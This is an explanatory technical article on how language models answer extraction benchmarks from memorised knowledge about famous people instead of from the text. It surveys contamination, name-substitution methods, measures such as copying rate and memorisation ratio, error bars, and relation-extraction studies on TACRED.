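# Memorisation and name-based shortcuts in language-model benchmarks built from public text

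## Public sources, extraction tasks and what models already know about people

Structured extraction is the task of reading a text and returning specified facts from it in fixed fields, such as a person's occupation, employer or date of birth. Benchmarks test how well language models do this, using texts paired with the answers that count as correct, called gold labels. Many benchmarks take their texts from the public web, which language models are also trained on. A model can therefore fill in a field from what it learned in training and get the same score as if it had taken the answer from the text.

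In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave models very short descriptions of people and a form with fields for occupation, age bracket, country and gender. Each field included the option "cannot determine". One description was "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden". Crow is a famous American singer, but the description doesn't mention her work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna still entered her occupation as entertainment, explaining that she "is identified as an entertainer". Anyone checking that answer against an encyclopedia would have marked it correct.

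The model had drawn on its parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and can state without a document. Its parameters are the numerical weights that training adjusts. A model takes a name-based shortcut when it answers from what it associates with a name instead of from the text.

### Where the texts come from

In *LLMStructBench* (2026), a typical extraction benchmark, the model receives a message in ordinary language, one worked example and a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each one takes. It must return a single object that fits the schema. *ExtractBench* (2026) sets a similar task with PDF documents and much larger schemas, and has explicit rules for fields with missing values. Well-formed output was a poor guide to correctness. In one subject area, models produced well-formed answers 90% of the time but passed only 12.5% of the time.

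The messages in *LLMStructBench* are synthetic, generated from structured data, so a model has little to remember about the people in them. Builders who want natural documents usually use existing ones, and Wikipedia is the obvious source. Its articles are free to reuse, and its sister database Wikidata holds many of the same facts in machine-readable form, so producing gold labels takes almost no extra work. MultiCoNER 2, a dataset for finding and classifying names in text, was built from Wikipedia links and Wikidata entries. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) uses it to illustrate the problem that Wikipedia is a common source of both training and test data. The paper adds that datasets built from news articles (CNN/DailyMail) and film reviews (IMDB) have the same weakness. Datasets built from broadcast transcripts, scripts and novels have it too, wherever copies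 circulate online.

*GeopoliticalQA* (2026) contains 5,525 question-and-answer pairs drawn from the public reports of 122 publishers. The paper warns that parts of those reports may be in models' training data, and advises readers to treat the results as a measure of retrieval and synthesis, not of recall. The warning is fair, but it doesn't prevent recall from affecting the scores. For *CL-bench* (2026), experts instead wrote documents around material that is absent from the public web or comes from very obscure fields. Without these documents, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks.

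Public-source benchmarks favour well-known people, mostly for practical reasons. A builder needs a text of some length and enough recorded facts to mark the answers against, and both are scarce for obscure people. In the sample of Wikidata entries that *Beyond Questions* (2026) examined, 62% had fewer than 20 recorded statements, and only the top 5% had 50 or more. A builder who needs to fill a form with a dozen fields therefore tends to choose people from that top 5%. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) observed that very popular subjects also often dominate question-answering datasets such as Natural Questions, and introduced PopQA to cover a wider range of fame.

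But exposure varies widely between benchmarks. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) searched Wikidata for the people and places that 20 benchmarks mention. HotpotQA, which is built from Wikipedia, had more than 20,000 matches, while the academic test MMLU and the commonsense test COPA had fewer than 100 each.

### Three kinds of memory

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions, answers or source documents in a model's training data. People discussing it often conflate the model's memory of the benchmark item, its memory of the source page and its general knowledge of the person, but each has a different remedy.

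A model has memory of the item when it has trained on the question together with its gold label. Sainz and colleagues regard this as the most harmful case, since a leaked test portion invalidates the experiment. They reported that ChatGPT could reproduce parts of CoNLL-2003, a popular dataset for recognising names, on which several research groups had been evaluating OpenAI's models. Keeping the test set private prevents this for as long as it stays private. Searching the training data for matching text is less dependable. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite earlier work in which such searches missed reworded test items, and training on those items raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4.

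A model can remember the source page even if the benchmark itself never leaked, because it was trained on the article from which someone later wrote the question. Keeping the test set private does not prevent this. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics benchmark built from published case reports. The reports are already in standard web crawls, so the benchmark is compromised from the day it is created.

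The natural test of whether a model has memorised a page is to show it the start of a passage and see whether it produces the rest word for word, but a capable model can sometimes guess the rest. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. Given Wikipedia passages from that data, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly in 7.54% of cases. It did so about 24% as often for comparable passages it had never seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. The test can also miss memorised passages, because a particular prompt may fail to bring them out.

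A model can know about a person without having seen the test item or its source page. It can learn Crow's occupation from thousands of reviews, interviews and concert listings, then apply that knowledge to a text written yesterday. This is not contamination under the definition above, and it has no exact place in the scheme that Angulo and colleagues propose. Their closest category is temporal contamination, where a model trained after the event that settled a question knows the answer as a fact about the world, even though no wording overlaps. They do supply a useful criterion, which is that prior access matters when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the capability the test claims to measure. Knowing Crow's occupation is the capability a music quiz measures, but in an extraction test it lets a model answer without extracting the occupation from the text.

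Current models hold many such facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after seeing the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it without that text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Fame affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and could recall 84.6% of those. For the least-viewed fifth, it had encoded 94.5% and could recall 63.3% of those.

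An extraction benchmark is more like the encoding test than the quiz. The model receives a passage about the subject, quite possibly the original one, and is then asked for a particular fact. Calderon and colleagues chose a similar arrangement because it primes memory so strongly. If a model fails the questions when given no text, a builder who concludes that memory is no threat may be underestimating the problem.

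Models differ in how much more they can recall about well-documented people. In *Beyond Questions*, the share of recorded facts that DeepSeek V3.2 could produce rose from 0.354 for the least documented subjects to 0.472 for the best documented. For Llama 4 Scout, the share stayed near 0.09 throughout.

Changing a name in the text mainly disrupts a model's use of general knowledge about the person, because the name is the usual cue for it. The model may still identify the subject of a detailed biography from other details. Memory of the page is more robust, since the rest of the wording is unchanged and can still prompt a memorised continuation. Memory of the benchmark item also survives, except where the name is the answer or an essential part of the question. A model that has seen the whole benchmark might therefore score just as well when the names change, so a steady score is weak evidence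 that the benchmark is uncontaminated. A fall in score also need not involve knowledge of any real person. Angulo and colleagues cite a study of newly written arithmetic problems about made-up characters, where models that had scored well often failed once the researchers renamed the characters, altered the numbers or inserted irrelevant clauses.

### Supported by the text, true of the person

Wang and Song distinguish whether the text supports a label from whether the label is true of the person named in it. Ordinary scoring merges the two. The table applies their distinction to the occupation field for Sheryl Crow.

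| | True of the person | Not true of the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the text** | The text describes her as a singer; the label is "singer". | The text describes her as a plumber in Winnipeg; the label is "plumber". |
| **Not supported by the text** | The text mentions only walks and a garden; the label is "singer". | The text mentions only walks and a garden; the label is "lawyer". |

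For structured extraction, both labels in the upper row are correct and both in the lower row are wrong. "Plumber" is correct even though the real Crow is not a plumber, since the text may contain an error or be about someone else with the same name. The name-based shortcut is the lower-left case.

Now suppose that the gold labels come from Wikidata. The scorer compares "singer" with Wikidata's entry for Crow, finds a match and awards the point, whatever the text contains. This method catches made-up labels such as "lawyer" but misses true labels that the text doesn't support, because the scorer checks only whether a label is true. In Wang and Song's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 labels for famous people when the texts supported none, and 354 of them (98.6%) agreed with Wikidata. A scorer relying on Wikidata would have marked those 354 correct, although all 359 were invalid.

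A benchmark like this fails to detect the shortcut and also rewards it, because the same scorer would penalise a model that answers only from the passage. If the gold label is "singer" and the passage never mentions singing, the answer "cannot determine" loses the point.

Human checking helps less than one might expect. Wang and Song note that coders who recognise the name may fill the gap from memory unless strictly instructed to use only the text. Random spot checks rarely find the revealing cases, because few texts pair a famous name with almost no information. When the text does state the fact, a model that uses the text and a model that relies on what it learned in training return the same label, so no scoring rule applied to that label alone can distinguish them.

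### What models attach to a name

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what models say about a person when given only a name. Staufer and Morehouse tested eight models on 50 features of a person, from eye colour to employer, using two sets of names. One set had 100 famous people for each feature, selected by the length of their Wikipedia articles and the number of views. The other had 100 invented names, made by combining common first names and surnames and screened with web searches to exclude real people. In a separate study, 303 residents of the European Union entered their own names, picked three features each and judged GPT-4o's answers.

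Outsiders can't score arbitrary sentences with commercial models, so the audit gave the model fragments such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho" and had it complete the last word. Each feature had up to five wordings, and the researchers tried the first two characters of the true answer and 20 random alternatives. They then discounted whatever the model would have produced for an unnamed "person". The method gives a ranked list of answers and a confidence figure, which is high when different probes lead to the same answer.

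Model confidence was high for famous people and consistently lower for invented names, although the gap varied by model. That comparison uses only confidence because accuracy can be measured for real people but not for invented ones, who have no true answers. The table shows GPT-4o's precision for famous people (the share of its selected answers that matched a recorded value) beside the share of its top guesses that everyday participants marked correct.

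| Field | Famous people | Everyday people |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 99% | 94% |
| Native language | 92% | 77% |
| Country of citizenship | 89% | 62% |
| Date of birth | 83% | 4% (2 of 44) |
| Occupation | 61% | 7% (2 of 30) |
| Employer | 37% | 14% (1 of 7) |

The lower rows are evidence of memorisation. A name offers almost no hint of a birthday or a job, so the drop in accuracy from famous to everyday people is hard to explain unless the model had learned facts about the famous ones. The upper rows mostly reflect inference, since a model can guess that "Maria" is a woman, or that someone with a Portuguese surname speaks Portuguese, without any record of the individual. The participants' answers fit this reading. Guesses were right 50.3% of the time for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% of the time for people who thought it didn't.

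Guesses were also right more often for details that participants had seen or put online (60.8%, compared with 32.2% for other details), which Staufer and Morehouse take as a sign that the guesses did not come from inference alone. This evidence is weak because sex or gender was both the easiest feature to guess and among the most likely to be online.

The exact percentages should be read with some caution. Each set of probes included the first two characters of the true answer, which made it easier to guess. The two columns were also scored differently, with an automatic matching rule for famous people and the participants' own judgments for everyone else. The rule accepted answers of similar meaning as well as exact ones, and it may have been too lenient with dates, since Qwen3 4B Instruct, a very small model, scored 73% on famous people's dates of birth but only 48% on their occupations.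 None of this comes near to explaining the gap between 83% and 4%.

In October 2026, Wang and Song gave three newer commercial models names with no other context. The models recognised 93–99% of 995 much-viewed public figures, and gave the right occupation for more than nine in ten of those they recognised. Two of the three, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, also reported recognising a specific person for 14–20% of the invented names.

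## How names are replaced and how the results are measured

Researchers cannot tell from a correct answer whether the model used the text or its memory, so they alter the text and check whether the answers change. Anonymisation removes or hides the details that identify the subject. Entity substitution replaces a name, place, date or figure with another of the same type throughout the text. Both are harder than they sound, and a score can fall either because the model can no longer use what it remembers or because the edit was done badly.

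### Altering a text

The first step is to find every mention of the names and facts that need to change. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (Yan, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) and *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) both used spaCy, a free tool that marks names, places and dates in a text. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) instead used a small language model, which found a little over 91% of the identifying details. At that rate, a biography with 30 mentions would keep two or three of them, and one may be enough to reveal the subject. That paper's tool also replaced text it should have left alone, changing "his wife" to "Azalea Kahler" in a medical exam question.

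The mentions then need linking, because a text that introduces Sheryl Crow may later call her "Crow", "she" or "the singer". Replacing only the full name leaves the surname in place. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) introduced a large reading test built from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Software grouped the mentions of each person, place or organisation and replaced every mention in a group with the same marker. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016) includes a hand check of 100 items from that test. Eight had serious linking errors, and another 17 were ambiguous or very hard even for people.

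For *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for every name and figure in 100 documents, and 15 people corrected the drafts. Each person mentioned in a document has an identifier with separate slots for full name, surname, nationality and pronouns, so a change to one slot can carry over to the others.

Replacements can come from the same dataset or from lists of real names, or they can be invented. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) replaces the original with a random entry of the same type from a bank of 76,953 names, places, dates and figures. The bank was taken from the passages of SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. Many of the replacements are real people and places, so a model may have memorised facts about them. Yan and colleagues used official lists of American first names and surnames, matched first names by gender, and averaged the results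 over five random draws to limit the effect of any one unusual name. Tighidet and colleagues had Claude invent names, then searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure that nobody already had them.

Each replacement has to appear everywhere the original name did, including in the question and the gold label. If a text now gives someone's employer as Larkwell Aviation instead of Boeing, the gold label must change to Larkwell Aviation too. Connected facts have to stay consistent, so a new birth date may require a new age, and Tighidet and colleagues wrote explicit rules for such cases. Placeholders, neutral markers such as PERSON-1, need a further step. Deußer and colleagues recorded what each marker stood for and restored the original names in the model's answers before scoring.

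Finally, someone has to check that the altered text still makes sense and still supports the new label. Longpre and colleagues asked human readers to find the answers in a sample of their texts. Their answers matched the gold label for 91% of the originals but 82% of the texts in which software had swapped the answer for another of the same type, a nine-point drop with no model involved. Correcting texts by hand is more reliable but takes much longer. Tighidet and colleagues spent about 200 hours on their 100 documents, and almost half of the questions and answers that Claude drafted needed changes.

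### What each replacement keeps and loses

The table shows six ways to replace a name.

| Replacement | "Sheryl Crow" becomes | What it keeps | What it loses or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | REDACTED | The place where the name stood | Loses the type of thing named and the links between mentions |
| Type label | PERSON | The type | Loses the difference between one person and another |
| Numbered placeholder | PERSON-1 | The type, and who is who | Loses hints of gender, language and origin |
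| Realistic invented name | Marian Tolfrey | The type, who is who, natural wording and any hints the researcher chooses to match | Loses the direct link to the real person |
| Near-miss spelling | Sheryl Crowe | Almost everything, often including recognition | Loses only the exact match |
| Another famous name | Serena Williams | The type, who is who and natural wording | Adds a second set of remembered facts |

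Replacing names can lower a model's score considerably if the replacements don't distinguish between characters. Deußer and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on reasoning problems from MuSR, a benchmark of long stories with several characters. The model scored 0.73 on the original texts and 0.70 with numbered placeholders, but 0.58 with type labels and 0.52 with redaction. Part of that loss may come from scoring, because an answer of REDACTED can't be matched to a particular name. Plain labels are enough when a text has only one or two people in it, and Wang and Song used PERSON for the subject and OTHER PERSON for anyone else.

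Models can also pick up clues from the markers' numbers, since the main subject of an article tends to come first. The procedure in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* therefore reshuffles the markers every time it loads an item, so a model in training can't learn that a particular marker is usually the answer. Shuffling doesn't stop anonymisation from removing details that a careful reader would rightly use, a problem called information loss. In one question that Deußer and colleagues tested, the Earth became LOC-1 and the Sun LOC-2. The model could no longer work out what happens in a solar eclipse, though it had answered correctly before the names were replaced.

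Realistic invented names avoid much of this, and Yan and colleagues' results suggest that natural wording can matter as much as lost knowledge. They trained BERT, an early language model, on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with web passages. On the subset with replaceable names, it answered 73.4% of the original questions correctly. Replacing the names in the answers with names from real-world lists reduced this to 50.4%, and using random letters reduced it to 25.4%. Both methods remove the original name, so the 25-point gap between them comes from the form of the replacement. On SQuAD, the corresponding scores were 81.2%, 78.8% and 76.9%.

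Yan and colleagues think the difference between the two datasets comes from how they were built. People marked SQuAD's answers in the passages, while TriviaQA's builders accepted any passage that contained the answer, even if the passage didn't support it, so a model trained on TriviaQA would be more likely to rely on names. BERT is now a very old model. GPT-4o mini did about the same or slightly worse with random strings than with numbered placeholders.

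An invented name is only useful if the model doesn't associate it with a real person. Wang and Song matched their invented names to each famous person's region and gender, and rejected any that belonged to a well-known person in Wikidata. Even then, all three of their models reported recognising some of the names, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for only about 5%. Replacing the name also leaves the rest of the biography intact, and the model may still be able to work out who it describes from those details, which is called re-identification.

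Models can usually recognise a famous person from a near-miss spelling of their name. Wang and Song changed famous names by one letter and asked models whether each resembled anyone they knew. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the real person in 66.0% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 79.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95.3%. But when texts gave no relevant facts, Luna filled in remembered details for only about 1% of the near-miss names. If a score stays stable with near-miss names, the model might have read the text, or it might have recognised the original name. Tighidet and colleagues told Claude not to invent names that were small edits of famous ones.

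Replacing a name with another famous person's name introduces the model's associations with the new person. Longpre and colleagues, for example, replaced Saint Peter with John Wayne in a passage about Saint Peter guarding the gates of heaven. For questions close to its training data, their model was more likely to answer with the new name when that name was more popular. A change in score after such a swap therefore reflects both the loss of the old associations and the addition of new ones. The swap can still be useful when a researcher wants the text to conflict with what the model learned about the named person, because a wrong answer that is true of the new person suggests a name-based shortcut.

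### Four measures

The simplest measure is the paired change in accuracy. For each field *i*, let *Oᵢ* be 1 if the model is right on the original text and 0 if it is wrong. Let *Aᵢ* be its score on the altered text, averaged if there are several altered versions. With *n* fields,

paired change = (1/*n*) × Σ (*Aᵢ* − *Oᵢ*)

A negative value means the model did worse on the altered texts. Tighidet and colleagues used this formula with ten altered versions of each document. They criticise an earlier benchmark, CofCA, for comparing real and fictitious texts that came with different questions, since one set of questions may have been harder.

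A drop in accuracy after names are replaced is consistent with a familiarity effect, meaning higher accuracy on texts about known subjects, whatever the cause. But editing a text can change a model's answers even when the facts stay the same. Longpre and colleagues replaced some answers with other names for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". They accepted both names and looked only at questions the model had answered correctly before the change. The model still gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15% of the time. In a sample of 40 of these answers, 40% were variants of the original answer that the strict scoring had marked wrong. A harmless edit like this is a useful comparison because it gives a rough idea of how much a score changes for reasons unrelated to memory.

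The copying rate is about the model's mistakes. It is the share of wrong answers on an altered text that match the answer to the original text:

copying rate = wrong answers that match the original answer ÷ all wrong answers on the altered texts

Tighidet and colleagues call this the Shortcut Rate and calculate it in two ways. In their main results, they pool all the wrong answers. In a follow-up test, they calculate a rate for each question and average those rates, counting a question with no mistakes as zero. The two results can differ greatly. If a model makes mistakes on 10 of 100 questions and every mistake copies the original answer, the pooled rate is 100% and the average over questions is 10%.

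Longpre and colleagues' memorisation ratio starts from questions that the model answered correctly on the original text. On the altered versions, let *pₒ* be the share of answers that match the original and *pₛ* the share that match the substitute:

memorisation ratio = *pₒ* ÷ (*pₒ* + *pₛ*)

The ratio measures how often the model gives the memorised answer when it gives one of the two answers. It leaves out all other answers, which can be common. For a model that could only select words from the passage, the ratio was close to zero, but the model gave a third answer at least 15% of the time. It had answered all of those questions correctly before the change.

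The way researchers present the altered fact affects both the copying rate and the memorisation ratio. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared a bare false statement, such as a wrong capital for a country, with a coherent passage containing the same claim. The passage made all 31 models more likely to give the answer in the text, raising its probability by a median of 0.19. Results from one-line contradictions may therefore exaggerate how often a model would ignore a full biography.

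The last measure leaves the text alone and changes only the name in it. A control name is an unknown name placed in the same text as a famous one, so that only the model's knowledge of the person differs. A remembered label here means the value recorded for the famous person, which the text does not support. The measure is

famous-name effect = rate of remembered labels with the famous name − rate of remembered labels with the control name

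Wang and Song score both the famous name and the control name against the famous person's remembered labels. If a model tends to guess "United States" for everyone, it does so under both names, and subtracting one score from the other removes those guesses. They use four types of control: the same first name with a new surname, the same surname with a new first name, a near-miss spelling, and an unrelated invented name. Keeping the first name helps separate knowledge of the person from what the first name suggests about gender. A near-miss spelling makes the effect look smaller if the model treats the misspelt name as the famous one.

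### Why whole documents matter for uncertainty

Fields from the same document are not independent. If a model confuses two people in a biography, it may get the employer, birthplace and date of birth wrong together. Counting these errors as three separate pieces of evidence makes the result look more certain than it is.

Allowing for questions that share a passage can greatly increase a score's standard error, which measures how much the score would vary with a different sample of questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. It was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he allowed for shared passages. For RACE-H, another reading test, the same correction raised the standard error by only 10%.

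Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions also works for one model on two versions of each text. Let *dᵢ* be *Aᵢ* − *Oᵢ* for each field, and let *d̄* be the average of these differences. Add up *dᵢ* − *d̄* within each document, square each document's total, and then

standard error = (1/*n*) × √(sum of the squared document totals)

The standard error rises when many changes in one document go in the same direction, because they add up to a large total for that document, and falls when changes within a document cancel out.

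Another method is the bootstrap, which draws documents at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result many times. Tighidet and colleagues draw whole documents. Wang and Song draw each famous person together with all the control names for that person, and repeat this 2,000 times. The software library *evalci* (2026) can resample whole groups. A third option is a statistical model that gives each document its own level of difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the simple version of this model, unlike Miller's formula, assumes the links between questions are equally strong in every document.

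Repeated versions of a text don't add people to the sample. Ten altered biographies of Sheryl Crow, or ten answers to the same question about her, are still evidence about one famous person.

### A worked example

The following benchmark and all its results are invented. It has 40 biographies of famous people with ten fields each, 400 in total. In the rewritten texts, new names, dates and places replace the originals, and all 400 gold labels change to match. In the placeholder texts, markers replace the identifying details, and a program turns the markers back into the original names before scoring.

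| Texts | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 368 | 32 | 92% |
| Rewritten | 352 | 48 | 88% |
| Placeholders | 324 | 76 | 81% |

The model's answers matched the gold labels 92% of the time, but this score doesn't measure how many of the 368 correct answers came from memory, which could be none or nearly all of them.

The 88% is more informative because the correct values in the rewritten texts are new, so the model cannot get them by remembering the real person. Apart from lucky guesses, it must have taken those 352 answers from the text. This is good evidence that it can extract answers without remembering them, at least from texts written like these, though it may still have relied on memory for the originals.

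The paired change is −4 points, a net loss of 16 fields. The model could have lost 16 correct answers and gained none, or lost 48 and gained 32. The loss might have occurred because familiarity with the people had been helping the model, because unfamiliar names are harder to follow, or because the rewriting introduced mistakes. Four points is less than half the drop that Longpre and colleagues found among human readers of automatically altered texts, so the builder should check the rewritten biographies by hand before attributing the loss to memorisation.

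The loss might also be chance. Suppose the model lost 24 answers and gained 8. If all 400 fields were independent, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the 95% interval would run from −6.7 to −1.3, which excludes zero. But suppose four people account for all the losses, with six fields each, and four others account for all the gains, with two fields each. Calculated over people rather than fields, the standard error is 3.1 points and the interval runs from about −10.1 to +2.1. This interval includes zero, so the same net loss of 16 fields is no longer reliable evidence of a fall.

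Of the 48 wrong answers on the rewritten texts, 2 match the real person's value, a copying rate of 4.2%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, assuming the errors are independent. The two matches also may not come from memorisation. If the rewriting missed a mention of the real birthplace, the model may have read it in the text. In a field with few possible values, such as country, a match could be a coincidence.

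The memorisation ratio is smaller still. The model got only 32 fields wrong on the originals, so at least 320 of its 352 correct answers on the rewritten texts must be for fields it also got right on the originals. The ratio is therefore at most 2 ÷ (2 + 320), or about 0.6%. It is much lower than the copying rate because the two copied answers are divided by a total that includes hundreds of correct answers instead of 46 other mistakes. Anyone who reports either number as "the memorisation rate" needs to specify which it is.

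The placeholder score is 11 points below the original score and 7 below the score on the rewritten texts. The rewritten texts don't contain the famous names either, so losing those names cannot explain the extra 7 points, and the full 11 points should not be attributed to memory. The extra 7 points could come from information loss, confusion between markers, failures to turn markers back into names, or chance. The 76 errors show that the model has trouble with this version of the task, but someone would have to read them to find out why.

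These results can't measure the effect of a famous name, because no text appears with both a famous name and a control name. To measure it, the builder could take texts that omit some of the facts in the form and test each one with a famous name and then with a control name. This would show whether the famous name leads the model to add facts that the text doesn't support, which none of the three scores in the table can show.

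### When copying is invisible

Suppose the builder changes only the names. Sheryl Crow becomes Marian Tolfrey, but the biography still describes a singer and the gold label is still "singer". A model that reads the text will answer correctly, but so will a model that recognises Crow from the details and relies on memory, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

When a field's gold label stays the same, the copying rate is always zero, because an answer that matches the original label is correct and isn't counted as an error. The memorisation ratio is meaningless for these fields, since the original and substitute answers are identical. Changing only the names can still affect accuracy. When Tighidet and colleagues did this for 400 questions whose answers stayed the same, the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, fell by 3.8 points. The drop is evidence that the names affected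 performance, but it doesn't show whether the model had been recalling answers or was just better at processing text with familiar names.

Detecting answers copied from memory requires changing the facts as well as the names. But a low copying rate on the altered texts doesn't show that the model made no use of memory on the originals. When the remembered answer differs from the one in the altered text, a model may detect the conflict and follow the text. The original text agrees with the remembered answer, so the model can answer from memory, or use memory to interpret an unclear passage, without any conflict.

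Wang and Song found this pattern in GPT-5.6 Luna. Under the standard instructions, the model never gave the memorised label when a text contradicted memorised facts about a famous person, so a copying test on those texts would have detected no reliance on memory. But the same model entered Sheryl Crow's occupation when the text mentioned only walks and a garden.

Replacing every name also removes the cue that would normally trigger recall of the original facts, so a model may copy none of them only because the text no longer shows whom it was originally about. Tighidet and colleagues therefore ran a test that kept the famous names and changed only the numbers and dates. Copying remained rare, which makes the missing cue a less likely explanation for their low copying rates. The test doesn't show how much memory contributes when the text is accurate, because the remembered answer is then also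 the correct one.

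## Relation extraction with the names or the sentence removed

In relation extraction, a system reads a text that mentions two things and chooses, from a fixed list, the relation the text states between them. Given "Steve Jobs co-founded Apple", it should link Apple to Steve Jobs with the relation "founded by". This is a simple kind of structured extraction, like filling in the founder field on a form about Apple. It is also useful for studying shortcuts, because researchers can easily give a model only the names from a sentence, or only the words around them.

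Most of these studies use TACRED, a benchmark of 106,264 examples. Each example is an English sentence with a marked subject and object, and the model picks one of 42 labels, such as "employee of" or "city of birth". The label "no relation" is correct for 79.5% of examples, so a model could be right most of the time by always choosing it. Researchers therefore report micro-F1, which gives no credit for "no relation". If *P* is the share of the model's reported relations that are correct, and *R* is the share of the relations in the gold labels that it finds, then

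F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

Most models in the early studies were first pretrained on a large body of general text and then fine-tuned on the benchmark's labelled training examples.

### Five versions of a sentence

In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained and tested three models on TACRED in five input formats. One was a convolutional network, an older design without language-model pretraining. The others were BERT and Matching the Blanks (MTB), a version of BERT further pretrained on sentences with some of the names hidden. The table gives their micro-F1 scores, with a made-up sentence to illustrate each format.

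| Input | Example | Convolutional network | BERT | MTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence and names | SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk | 0.547 | 0.683 | 0.691 |
| Sentence, with types for names | ORGANIZATION was founded by PERSON | 0.591 | 0.686 | 0.696 |
| Sentence only | SUBJECT was founded by OBJECT | 0.441 | 0.570 | 0.581 |
| Names only | SpaceX, Elon Musk | 0.434 | 0.466 | 0.433 |
| Types only | ORGANIZATION, PERSON | 0.295 | 0.277 | 0.304 |

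When BERT had the sentence, it did as well with types as with names, and 95.7% of its correct answers were the same in both formats. Nearly all the useful information in a name was therefore whether it referred to a person, an organisation or a date. Names do contain more information than that, since BERT scored 0.466 from names alone and 0.277 from types alone. But a names-only score measures what a model can do without a sentence, so the ratio of 0.466 to 0.683 does not show that names account for two-thirds of BERT's performance on complete examples.

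Removing both names and types lowered BERT's score by 0.113. To find out why, Peng and colleagues sampled errors that BERT made only after this removal, and discarded examples with wrong gold labels. In 42% of the rest, the sentence still had a clear pattern that expressed the relation. One described a man as "Nicaraguan deputy to the Central American Parliament", but BERT failed to identify him as a member. In another 31%, even a person would struggle to identify the relation without the names. The remaining 27% had become ambiguous. For example, a sentence about a woman's transfer to a camp in Iraq no longer shows whether the place is a country or a province once "Iraq" is hidden.

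Peng and colleagues suggest that in the 42%, BERT may have relied on the names when it had them. That is plausible, but a model can also misread a clear sentence because a placeholder makes it look odd. In the other 58%, replacing the names removed information.

Names sometimes led BERT to the wrong answer. For a sentence about a woman who "was born in Washington state", BERT predicted state of residence instead of state of birth. In the training examples, "Washington" had appeared only with the residence label.

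### When names beat the sentence

*More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a review by much of the same team, compares names-only and masked input on four benchmarks. Masked input replaces each name with a marker. The scores use different measures, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark and measure | Examples labelled "no relation" | Complete input | Names masked | Names only |
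|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki80, accuracy | None | 0.861 | 0.734 | 0.763 |
| Wiki-Distant, area under the curve | 47.6% | 0.222 | 0.145 | 0.173 |
| NYT-10, area under the curve | 79.4% | 0.349 | 0.216 | 0.185 |
| TACRED, F1 | 79.5% | 0.666 | 0.554 | 0.412 |

On Wiki80 and Wiki-Distant, both built from Wikipedia, models did better with only the names than with only the sentence. Han and colleagues call this contrary to human intuition, but the second column suggests a partial explanation. In Wiki80 every pair of names has a relation, so the model only has to guess which one. In TACRED and NYT-10 it must usually recognise that the sentence states no relation, which the names can't show.

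The labelling method matters too. For Wiki-Distant, researchers found sentences that mention two things linked in Wikidata and assumed that each sentence states the link. "Bill Gates retired from Microsoft" can therefore receive the label "founder", and a model that guesses from the names is marked correct, as with Sheryl Crow's occupation. NYT-10 has the same kind of labels, yet masked input did better there, so noisy labels can't be the whole explanation.

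### Why replacement studies disagree

Later studies kept the sentence and swapped the names. In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of people and organisations in TACRED's test sentences with random names of the same type, drawn from 902,007 people and 24,933 organisations in Wikipedia. They reported that F1 fell by 30–50%. They also found errors in the original annotations of more than 10% of the test examples, such as the word "his" marked as an organisation. Removing faulty examples left 12,419 of the 15,509 sentences.

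The 30–50% figure is a worst case, because the program kept drawing new names for each sentence until the model made an error, up to 200 times. If each draw had an independent 1% chance of causing an error, the model would be right 99% of the time with random names, but it would have only a 13% chance of answering correctly on all 200 draws for a given sentence (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

Some replacements also removed useful clues. In a sentence about a murder victim and her mother, both surnamed Kercher, the new names were Sanju Yadav and Matti Koistinen. The sentence still contained the word "mother", but the two people no longer shared a surname, and the model stopped identifying one as the other's child.

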